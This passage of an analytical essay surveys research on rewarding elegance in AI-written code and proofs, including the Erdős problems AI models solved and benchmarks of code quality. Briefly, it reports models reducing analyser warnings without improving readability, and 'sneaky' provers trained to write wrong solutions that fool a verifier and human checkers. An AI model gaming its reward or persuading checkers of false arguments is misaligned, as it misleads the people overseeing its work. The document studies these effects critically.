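Researchers often evaluate a trained model with the same measure they used as the reward, which can make the training look more successful than it was. Of the 124 studies of training for code quality in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the training targeted.

Kadam's own experiment rewarded two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models for code that passed its tests without any warnings from an analyser. For a fair comparison, both the trained and the untrained models made four attempts at each task, and a program chose among the attempts using the tests given in the task and the number of warnings.

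The trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability warnings, 13 per thousand lines instead of 19 for one model and 14 instead of 21 for the other. But human raters scored it only 0.07 points higher on average on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

This is surprising because warnings were otherwise a good guide to what people thought of the code. Across 440 programs, the rank correlation between the number of warnings and Kadam's ratings was −0.81. Ordinarily, when a program has few warnings, it's probably because somebody organized it well. But a model rewarded for avoiding warnings can remove them without making the code easier to read. A modest improvement is still possible, but the ratings give little evidence of one.

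The effect on correctness was unclear. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, the trained and untrained models did about equally well, though the experiment could have missed a loss of up to about six percentage points. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark, one trained model scored 5.7 points lower than its untrained counterpart and the other scored 6.5 points higher. Kadam suspects that the loss is specific to that benchmark, since the model that scored lower may have seen the problems before and was already close to the maximum score.

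### Shortening formal proofs

Formal proofs allow a cleaner experiment because the proof checker catches every mistake. Models trained only to produce proofs that pass the checker often write very long ones. One system's Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as the informal version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs.

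They started with 145,000 machine-written proofs. The model proposed four shorter versions of each, Lean discarded the invalid ones, and the researchers trained the model on those that were at least 20% shorter than the original. They then repeated the process with the shortened proofs. They also trained a version by reinforcement learning. If |x| is the length of the original proof in tokens and |y| the length of the new one, the reward for a valid proof that is no longer than the original is

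(|x| − |y|) / |x|

All other attempts earn 0, including a five-token "proof" that Lean rejects. A valid proof cut from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75.

Gu and colleagues tested the system on proofs of 194 miniF2F problems, which are mostly at high-school level, and 75 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They had the model shorten each proof repeatedly, keeping the shortest valid version each time, for a total of 2,432 attempts per proof. The average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 for miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 for Putnam.

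None of this affected correctness, because the system keeps the original proof whenever an attempt fails. In one set of trials, only 63% of the proposed miniF2F proofs and 27% of the Putnam ones were valid. Without a checker, shortening proofs this aggressively would have turned many correct proofs into wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning also reduced variety, as it does when the reward is for correctness alone. On a single attempt, the version trained with it shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 64%, compared with 49% for the other version. But on the best of 32 attempts, it did slightly worse on miniF2F (71% against 72%) and clearly worse on Putnam (21% against 26%).

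### Is the shortest proof the most readable?

Lean users call shortening a proof for its own sake "golfing", because in golf the lowest score wins. Golfing helps readers up to a point. Some of what ProofOptimizer removed was padding, such as commands that did nothing. But golfing can also remove the parts of a proof that explain it.

One of the test problems gives three equations, 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof, at 214 tokens, laboriously shows that b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, then works out that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

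```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

`linarith` and `nlinarith` call programs that search for a proof automatically. A reader learns that a is −4 but never sees the values of b and c. A person might instead add the three equations to get 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5. Subtracting this from each equation gives 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. Neither formal proof contains this argument, which uses the symmetry of the problem and shows where the numbers come from.

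In another problem, two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the task is to prove that m + n is at least 72. The original proof tried every value of m up to 71, but used a quick check to eliminate 69 of them before trying any values of n. The shortened version left out the check and tried every pair, which took Lean 75 seconds instead of 5. A mathematician would write m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor and ab = 14. Then a and b must be 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, so m + n is 120 or 72.

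Most of the shortened proofs, however, ran faster than the originals. When Gu and colleagues minimized computing effort instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared, but the miniF2F proofs averaged 96 tokens instead of 75. This suggests that such a system improves whatever its designers measure and may worsen other qualities, even when correctness is guaranteed.

The length of a formal proof also depends on how much the available commands can do. If Lean had a command that searched for domino coverings, the exhaustive proof about the cut chessboard would be one word long, shorter than the colouring argument. Golf therefore rewards brute force as readily as insight if someone has already packaged the brute force in a command. Gu and colleagues hope that simplification will make machine proofs readable, but they measured length, running time and usefulness as training data, not how well people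 understood the results.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues rewarded something closer to readability. They wanted to reverse a loss of legibility, by which they meant how clear and easy to check a solution is. They repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool it.

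A small verifier presumably can't fill in large gaps, so the helpful prover has to write the steps out. As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately.

But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training a model to convince readers evidently makes its true arguments easier to follow and its false ones harder to catch, so rewarding it for being convincing is safe only when something else establishes which arguments are true. The helpful prover was rewarded for being convincing only when its solution was correct.

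The later experiments on code and formal proofs mostly replaced the weak reader with an analyser or a token count. These measures take less compute and are less susceptible to persuasive writing, but they test readability less directly.

### Rewarding scientific taste

Correctness is harder to build into the reward when a model proposes research instead of carrying it out. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and uses citations to measure impact. This definition covers choosing what to work on, not writing a proof or a program.

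Models were trained on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict, from the titles and abstracts, which paper in each pair had more citations. A prediction counted as right only if the model chose the more-cited paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, perhaps because it often picked the same position in both orders.

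Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge, with 4 billion parameters, as a reward model. A 30-billion-parameter model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three other LLMs preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time.

When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the panel still preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what language models tend to rate highly in a research proposal, since the judge and the panel could share those preferences. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, so it seems to have learned something more from them.

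Nobody carried out the proposed research, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so the reward contains nothing like c. An abstract that promises to solve a famous problem by a simple method would have a great impact if the method worked, but a judge that reads only the abstract has little way of telling whether it does.

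## Whether a sense of beauty leads to true results or away from them

Mathematicians can't know in advance which ideas will work, and many say that a sense of beauty helps them decide what to try next. Henri Poincaré wrote in his 1908 essay on mathematical invention that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only the harmonious ones reach consciousness, because they appeal to the mathematician's feeling for elegance. He believed these were also the combinations most likely to be useful.

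### Trying the tidy idea first

A sense of beauty could lead to true results for ordinary reasons. A tidy approach has few cases and few choices to make, so a mathematician usually finds out soon whether it fails. It also tends to depend on few special features of the problem, so if it succeeds, it will often work on other problems too, as the colouring argument for the cut chessboard does.

Tidy ideas can be worth trying first even if they are less likely to work, because they take less time to explore. Suppose a tidy approach takes a week to explore and works 10% of the time, while a messy one takes ten weeks and works 15% of the time. Tidy approaches then yield an average of 0.1 successes per week, compared with 0.015 for messy ones.

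The trouble starts when everyone makes the same choice. If a hundred mathematicians all try the same tidy approach to a problem, the chance that it works is still 10%. If ten of them each tried a different messy approach with an independent 15% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a habit that is sensible for each person could leave a solvable problem open for decades. Something like this may have happened to two of Paul Erdős's problems, which AI models solved in the spring of 2026.

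### A problem about primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The prime numbers form such a set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200, because doubling any of them gives a number outside the range. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set A by the sum

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a), over all a in A

This sum is about 1.637 for the primes. Jared Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set has a larger sum.

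Erdős problem 1196 is about sets whose members are all large. In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. According to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the best earlier bound was Lichtman's, e^γ π/4, or about 1.399, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

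In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, as Scientific American reports in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model proved that the sum is at most 1 plus an error of order 1/log x, which settles the conjecture.

### Two ways to walk down to 1

The old and new arguments are easiest to compare when both are described as random walks that start at very large numbers and end at 1. People developed this framework afterwards, and the model's proof did not quite use it. At each step, the walk divides the current number by one of its factors. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can meet a primitive set A at most once. If the walk reaches each number n with probability at least c/(n log n), the expected number of meetings with A is at least c · f(A)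 and at most 1, so f(A) is at most 1/c. The task is to find a walk with c close to 1.

Much of the work since Erdős's first paper on the subject, in 1935, had in effect divided by the largest prime factor at each step. Starting from 12, this gives the walk 12, 4, 2, 1. Such a walk can be set up to reach n with probability roughly e^−γ/(n log P), where P is the largest prime factor of n. Since P is at most n, we can take c to be about e^−γ, which gives a bound of about e^γ, or 1.78. Lichtman had improved the bound to 1.399 with further ideas.

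This opening could never have reached 1 using only the walks' meetings with A. Some sets that are not primitive also meet each of these walks at most once, and the conjecture is false by a factor of e^γ for the larger class that includes them.

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof instead used the von Mangoldt function, Λ. Λ(q) is log p if q is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise. Number theorists have long known that

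Σ Λ(q) = log n, over all divisors q of n

For n = 12, the divisors with non-zero weights are 2, 3 and 4. Their weights are log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12. In general, each prime contributes its logarithm once for every time it appears in the factorization of n, so the identity restates the fact that n is the product of its prime factors.

Dividing the weights by log n turns them into probabilities. The new walk goes from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, it goes to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each.

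To see why this walk does better, imagine water flowing down through the numbers. A comment on the problem's page, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, gives a short proof along these lines. Let an amount 1/(m log m) flow out of each number m, and divide it among the numbers m/q in the proportions above. The amount that n receives from nq is

1/(nq log(nq)) · Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q) / (nq (log n + log q)²)

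To find the total that n receives, we have to add this up over all q. A theorem of Franz Mertens implies that the sum of Λ(q)/q for q up to y is close to log y, so we can replace the sum by an integral over t = log q:

(1/n) ∫₀^∞ dt/(log n + t)² = 1/(n log n)

The water flowing into n therefore almost matches the water flowing out. Over all numbers from x upwards, the errors add up to about 1/log x. A similar calculation shows that the total flow from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is about 1. All the water that passes through a member of A must later flow below x, and none of it passes through two members. The total amount passing through the members of A is f(A), so f(A) can exceed 1 only by an error of order 1/log x.

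### A Book proof with a poor write-up

Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture himself and got stuck. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he called the model's solution "a Book Proof of the result", meaning that it belonged in Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. He praised the idea but criticized the exposition, telling Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand what it meant.

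*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts how Lichtman and Nat Sothanaphan turned the output into a readable proof. One commenter on Bloom's page thought it dwelt on routine steps without stressing the most original ones, a pattern familiar from First Proof.

Lichtman compared the discovery to a new chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention" (quoted in Castelvecchi 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Terence Tao similarly told *Scientific American* that people had collectively made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

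Convention explains a good deal of this. Erdős's method had worked, and later papers, including Lichtman's own, built on it. The case against aesthetics is weaker, because if the new proof belongs in the Book, a love of beauty should have drawn people towards it. But the opening may have looked ugly before anyone knew where it led, since Λ can seem odd and unmotivated at first.

Experts also struggled to agree on what the wrong turn had been. One commenter on Bloom's page thought the older work had moved the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI proofs stayed with whole numbers. Another replied that the older arguments were, if anything, too discrete. The first commenter then described the difference another way, saying that the older methods tracked a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new ones used all its prime factors. If experts can't easily say which preference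 misled them, it is hard to be confident that it was aesthetic.

The method did generalise, as people expect of elegant ideas. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove another conjecture from 1966, on long chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin. They also used it to settle a question about the prime 2 that Lichtman's earlier work had left open, and to give a shorter proof of the theorem from his thesis. AI helped with these results to varying degrees. But the researchers could not use the method to recover the sharpest known form of one related theorem.

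Tidiness was a less reliable guide to the details. The von Mangoldt walk sometimes divides by a power of a prime, so it can jump from 12 to 3 without visiting 4 or 6, the products of two primes that lie in between. Alexeev and colleagues had to adjust the walk to prevent such jumps in several proofs. A neater-looking alternative divides the current number n by only one prime at a time, choosing p with probability proportional to log p multiplied by the number of times p divides n. Commenters found an elegant formula for weights that suit this walk, but it contains an extra factor that depends on the repeated primes in n, so it doesn't immediately solve the problem. One commenter suspected that more suitable weights exist but may have no elegant formula.

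### Why nobody had disproved the unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give at most 8 such pairs, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. On a large grid, a finer spacing can give more pairs. With a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5 it has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², and with a spacing of 1/65 it has 36. But a finer grid needs more points to cover the same area, so the number of pairs per point grows slowly as n increases.

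In 1946, Erdős showed that a carefully chosen grid of n points has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1, for some constant c > 0. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε > 0. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

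We can think of Erdős's grid as the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. To get more unit distances, Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, such as 5 and 13. The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. Each system gives a lattice in many dimensions, which the construction projects onto the plane.

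The *Remarks* includes individual comments from the nine mathematicians who wrote it, four of whom praised the argument in aesthetic terms. Noga Alon thought it applied number theory "in an elegant and clever way". Daniel Litt found it "quite clever and natural". Melanie Matchett Wood called it a beautiful application of number theory, and Arul Shankar described it as a clean execution of "a very beautiful idea". Shankar also thought the proof was quite well written, but this is little evidence about the model's own writing, because people had used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition before the mathematicians saw it.

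Other remarks help explain why nobody had found the construction. Will Sawin pointed out that the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid replaces the numbers a + bi with another single number system. Every such system gives exactly Erdős's bound, so there is no sign that the choice matters and no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample, had thought of letting the systems grow without limit, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to think through.

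Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance conjecture, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The conjecture implies a similar one about how many different distances n points must determine, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had nearly proved. Gowers took this as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved. The story was neat, but a false conjecture can have true consequences.

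The idea looked unpromising at the start, but none of the three called it ugly. Sawin's calculation could have discouraged even a mathematician with no sense of beauty. The idea looked beautiful by the end, and Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they spent on the AI proof. If so, the problem lacked attention, which AI makes easier to supply. When exploring a messy approach takes almost no effort, there is much less reason to restrict the search to tidy ones. Shankar noted that most of the model's reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample, and Tsimerman thought AI systems could persist in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed.

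Mathematicians may learn less from even an elegant counterexample than they would have from a proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thought the counterexample showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected. But he expected some geometers to be disappointed that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

### Digesting a proof

Tao divides mathematical problem-solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means turning the result into a coherent exposition that relates it to past and future work. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post about problem 1196 on the blog What's new, he wrote that AI tools had made generation and verification extremely fast, but that digestion was still slow and needed expert attention.

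When mathematicians rework an AI's proof, they can change the mathematics as well as the wording. The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture used many primes and had to balance their number against other quantities. After reading it, Sawin realized that a single prime was enough, and Alon and colleagues called the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. People who admire the finished proof are therefore partly admiring human work.

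Researchers in other fields have begun to work through AI proofs to understand them before publishing them. For example, *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) contains two reductions (arguments that one problem is at least as hard as another) that different team members found independently with LLMs. The team studied the output to extract the geometric intuition, then kept both reductions because each offered a different insight.

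In an open letter of September 2026, which Li and colleagues quote, twenty-five Fields Medalists described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. The number theorist Andrew Granville worries that mathematicians who leave the rigorous details to AI will understand less. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), he said that his own understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty". If he is right, reading a beautifully digested proof does not give the same understanding as struggling with the problem.

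Litt thinks that, even without such understanding, models are good at long calculations, combining familiar methods and searching through huge numbers of possibilities, according to the summary of a podcast, Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026). He considers them weaker at intuition and at finding the right questions.

Litt's slides, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, describe a quantity that he and two colleagues knew was either 50 or 51. No model could prove unaided that it was at most 50, and neither could the mathematicians in an hour or two of trying. The mathematicians then computed some examples and guessed a geometric explanation involving a special kind of line on a three-dimensional shape. Google's Gemini Deep Think proved the guess by combining several obscure facts. Litt concluded that finding the right explanation had taken substantial human work, which existing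 tools seemed unable to do alone. Many similar attempts to improve the paper produced dozens of pages of incorrect arguments.

The same slides show that the division of labour isn't always so clear. When Litt had a model expand two sketched proofs, he preferred its handling of one step to his own and used it in the paper. In another project, he had Codex write tools to search for certain geometric objects. He called the code "extremely low quality", but it found thousands of examples that helped him form conjectures.

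In Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, Litt said that persistent models might settle some well-known conjectures with existing ideas, but that others would need new concepts. He doubted that patience alone would be enough for the hardest problems.

Gowers suggested a way to measure how much insight a proof requires. Suppose experts could reconstruct the proof in time t if given a hint k bits long. Without the hint, they could try all 2^k possible hints, so he proposed a measure of difficulty something like 2^k + t. A long routine calculation makes t large, and a surprising idea makes k large. Gowers guessed, admitting that he was speculating wildly, that the unit distance disproof needs a fairly short hint and that Guth and Katz's proof needs a considerably longer one.

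### Is beauty evidence of truth?

Once someone has checked a proof, nobody needs its beauty as evidence that it is correct. Before the check, simplicity can mislead, as when ProofRank's judge favoured wrong proofs that skipped the hard part. Beauty could be more useful as evidence earlier, when a mathematician is choosing a conjecture or an approach and has nothing to check yet.

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argued that a sense of beauty might help because scientists learn what to find beautiful from what has worked. If successful theories tend to have a certain kind of symmetry or simplicity, the community comes to value that feature in new theories. He called this "aesthetic induction". On this account, taste reflects past results, so it is a good guide as long as new problems resemble old ones. When they don't, taste can hold scientists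 back until enough successes accumulate to change it. Kepler's elliptical orbits, for instance, offended astronomers who expected the planets to move in circles.

Theo Kuipers (2002), in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth*, largely agreed, but explained the process by people's tendency to like what they meet often. People could then grow fond of a feature that happened to accompany success without contributing to it. Cain Todd (2008), in *Unmasking the Truth Beneath the Beauty*, doubted that such judgements are aesthetic. A scientist who calls a theory beautiful may just mean that it explains a lot with few assumptions. In that case, its beauty is not an additional reason to believe it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Lost in Math* (2018), blamed physicists' taste for symmetry and "natural" numbers for predictions of new particles that the Large Hadron Collider failed to find.

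Problem 1196 fits McAllister's account fairly well. Number theorists favoured an opening that had worked for them since 1935, and it was a poor guide to the next result. But habit alone could also explain this, and nobody measured their tastes. Lichtman's reaction also fits poorly with a strict version of the account, because he admired an unfamiliar approach almost at once, although it had no long record of success.

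It is hard to tell from history whether a sense of beauty leads to true results, because people mostly remember the beautiful ideas that worked. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 ideas, 100 of them beautiful, and 20% of ideas work whether or not they are beautiful. Then 20 beautiful ideas and 180 plain ones work. If people remember all the beautiful successes, a fifth of the plain ones and none of the failures, they will remember 56 ideas, 36% of them beautiful, although only 10% of the successful ideas were. Beauty will seem to make an idea more likely to work even though it made no difference.

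Mathematicians polish the proofs that work and abandon the ideas that don't, so successful ideas may look more beautiful partly because they succeeded. Testing whether beauty is evidence of truth would require recording aesthetic judgements before the outcome was known and counting the beautiful ideas that failed. Poincaré noticed such failures, writing that when a sudden inspiration turned out to be false, it was almost always one that would have pleased the mathematician's sense of elegance if it had been true.

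Reports of AI successes have the same bias. A commenter on Bloom's page pointed out that people were running models thousands of times on Erdős's problems and reporting little except the successes, so the proof of problem 1196 might have been luck. The commenter suggested rerunning the model on the same problem and reporting the results whatever they were.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, supplied ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, with the model instructed not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, so the first success probably wasn't a fluke. In almost all the runs, the model tried to construct a random chain of the kind described above, but it never highlighted the von Mangoldt walk that experts had come to admire. The two runs without a claimed proof had the longest outputs, at 6,826 and 8,780 bytes, while none of the others exceeded 5,919. This links brevity with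 success on only one problem, and a failed attempt may simply take more explaining.

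## Whether models' code and proofs are becoming more elegant

Many of the complaints about clumsy code and proofs concern models that companies have since replaced. Newer models get more work right, but that doesn't mean their correct work is more elegant.

To test whether newer models write more elegant code and proofs, a researcher should give older and newer models the same tasks and have the same graders judge the results. Only correct outputs should count, since a wrong proof that skips the hard part can look simpler than a right one. The models should also get the same ordinary prompt, because instructions can also change style. In ProofRank, a mild request to be brief typically raised a model's conciseness rating about as much as the rating rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

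Comparing only correct outputs can still be unfair to the newer model. Suppose both models solve the same 50 easy tasks in 20 lines each, and the newer one also solves 25 hard tasks in 80 lines each. The newer model's correct programs then average 40 lines, twice the older model's average, even though the two models' programs are equally long on the easy tasks. The fairest comparison uses only the tasks that both models solved.

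### What maintainers accept

METR's study of maintainers covered five models, just enough to attempt a trend. After adjusting for how often the maintainers accepted human patches, METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It also depends heavily on what one includes:

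| Patches included | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Leading models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The negative figure for scikit-learn means that acceptance rose faster than test scores there. The row for leading models leaves out GPT-5. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, so the main estimate may partly reflect a difference between the two companies. The standard errors also don't account for the choice of models, and another five could have produced a different trend.

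Even if the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate really was widening, the quality of the working code could have stayed the same. Suppose maintainers always accept 40% of the patches that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, the share of all patches accepted rises from 20% to 28%, and the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 42.

METR's figures fit this explanation. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which narrows the average gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate from 34.9 points to 24.2. Those gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed on average and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 39% of those that passed. The gap grew by 15.5 points a year before the adjustment and 9.6 after it, which implies that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the acceptance rate by about 12.5, or 45% as much.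 Since 45% is slightly above 39%, these rough figures suggest that the share of passing patches that maintainers accepted was steady or rising slightly.

Code quality and correctness did not improve at the same rate. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

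### Quality among working solutions

FrontierCode covers newer models, but Cognition has revised it twice. When Lu and colleagues introduced it in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. On version 1.1, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 54.6%. The difference between these scores doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the versions differ. Version 1.1, for instance, gives no credit to runs that looked up a solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Epoch AI lists results for the current version, 2.0, separately.

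Scores within one version mix correctness with quality. Because failing a blocker earns zero, a model can raise its score just by making fewer mistakes. Dividing a model's score by its pass rate roughly separates the two, since it gives the average score of the solutions that passed. A model that passes 40% of the time and scores 30% averages 75% on its passing solutions, and so does one that passes 60% of the time and scores 45%. This average still misses any quality requirement that a maintainer made a blocker. Cognition reports both scores and pass rates, but Epoch AI's chart shows only scores.

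Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, makes the division easier. The "basic" rate counts solutions that work. The "tasteful" rate counts working solutions that also satisfy the task's rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade the last two. Dividing the tasteful rate by the basic rate gives the share of working solutions that pass the quality checks:

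| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working solutions that pass the quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |

The three OpenAI models ran at the same effort setting, and each did better than the one before. Opus 4.8 solved slightly fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but passed the quality checks far more often on the tasks it solved, so quality can improve without correctness improving.

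Opus 5 appears to have lost some of that improvement. But it also solved many more tasks than Opus 4.8, and the additional tasks may have been harder to solve neatly. Each model has only about 40 to 60 working solutions, so the 13-point drop could also be due to chance. The 24-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing.

The judges could still share tastes with the models they grade, since both come from the same two companies. At least one published figure has also changed. Snorkel AI originally reported a tasteful rate of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5, and the leaderboard now lists 34.7%.

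### Proofs from successive models

ProofRank comes closer to a fair comparison, because Petrov and colleagues used a standard prompt and compared the style of two models' proofs only on problems that both had solved. Three companies have an older and a newer model in the results:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash → 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% → 93% | 30% → 71% | 48% → 72% |
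| Conciseness | 1295 → 1944 | 1117 → 463 | 1144 → 1973 |
| Computational ease | 1566 → 1609 | 1260 → 852 | 988 → 1636 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 1338 → 1256 | 1247 → 1096 | 1266 → 1306 |
| Diversity | 1236 → 1135 | 1094 → 1227 | 1311 → 1246 |

All three newer models are more accurate, but their styles changed in different ways. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these ratings imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would write the more concise proof in about 84% of comparisons with GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.7 Flash would write the less concise one in about 84% of comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash.

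Some of the change in the Gemini models is padding. Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 3.7 Flash as often restating the goal, defining steps in great detail and repeating the result before the final answer. An editor could delete much of this without changing the argument. But the newer model's proofs also rely more on heavy calculation, which deleting sentences would not fix. The older model should win on that measure about 74% of the time.

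GPT's fall in cognitive simplicity is much smaller than its gain in conciseness. The judge should find GPT-5.4's proof easier to follow just over half the time (about 55%). Simplicity may have fallen because terser proofs leave more for the reader to work out, or because the newer model uses less obvious ideas, which Hardy might have counted as an improvement.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did better than the older V3.2 on all three measures of a single proof, though it may also be a more expensive kind of model, in which case the two differ in more than age. Its proofs varied less across several attempts, as did GPT-5.6 Sol's.

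These differences seem fairly stable. When Petrov and colleagues gave every model the same six instructions to change its style, the models' order stayed similar for five of them, with rank correlations of at least 0.79.

However, the problems are all from high-school competitions, and a style that suits them may not suit research. First Proof tested research-level proofs, but its batches aren't comparable enough to show a trend.

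### When agents extend their own code

Poor structure may do little harm until someone has to change the program. To see what happens then, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs in a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and its earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

One program searches source code for patterns. At first it has to handle only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth checkpoint Go, Rust and Java too. An agent that starts by writing the whole program around Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

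Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function f a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

where CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity, or number of independent paths. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total.

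Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If an agent adds a new feature to the large function, bringing it to a CC of 20 and 121 lines, erosion rises to 220/300, or 73%. If it instead writes a fifth small function with the same CC and length as the other four, erosion falls to 160/260, or 62%.

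Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a single helper function would have been enough.

The averages for successive models were:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
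|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
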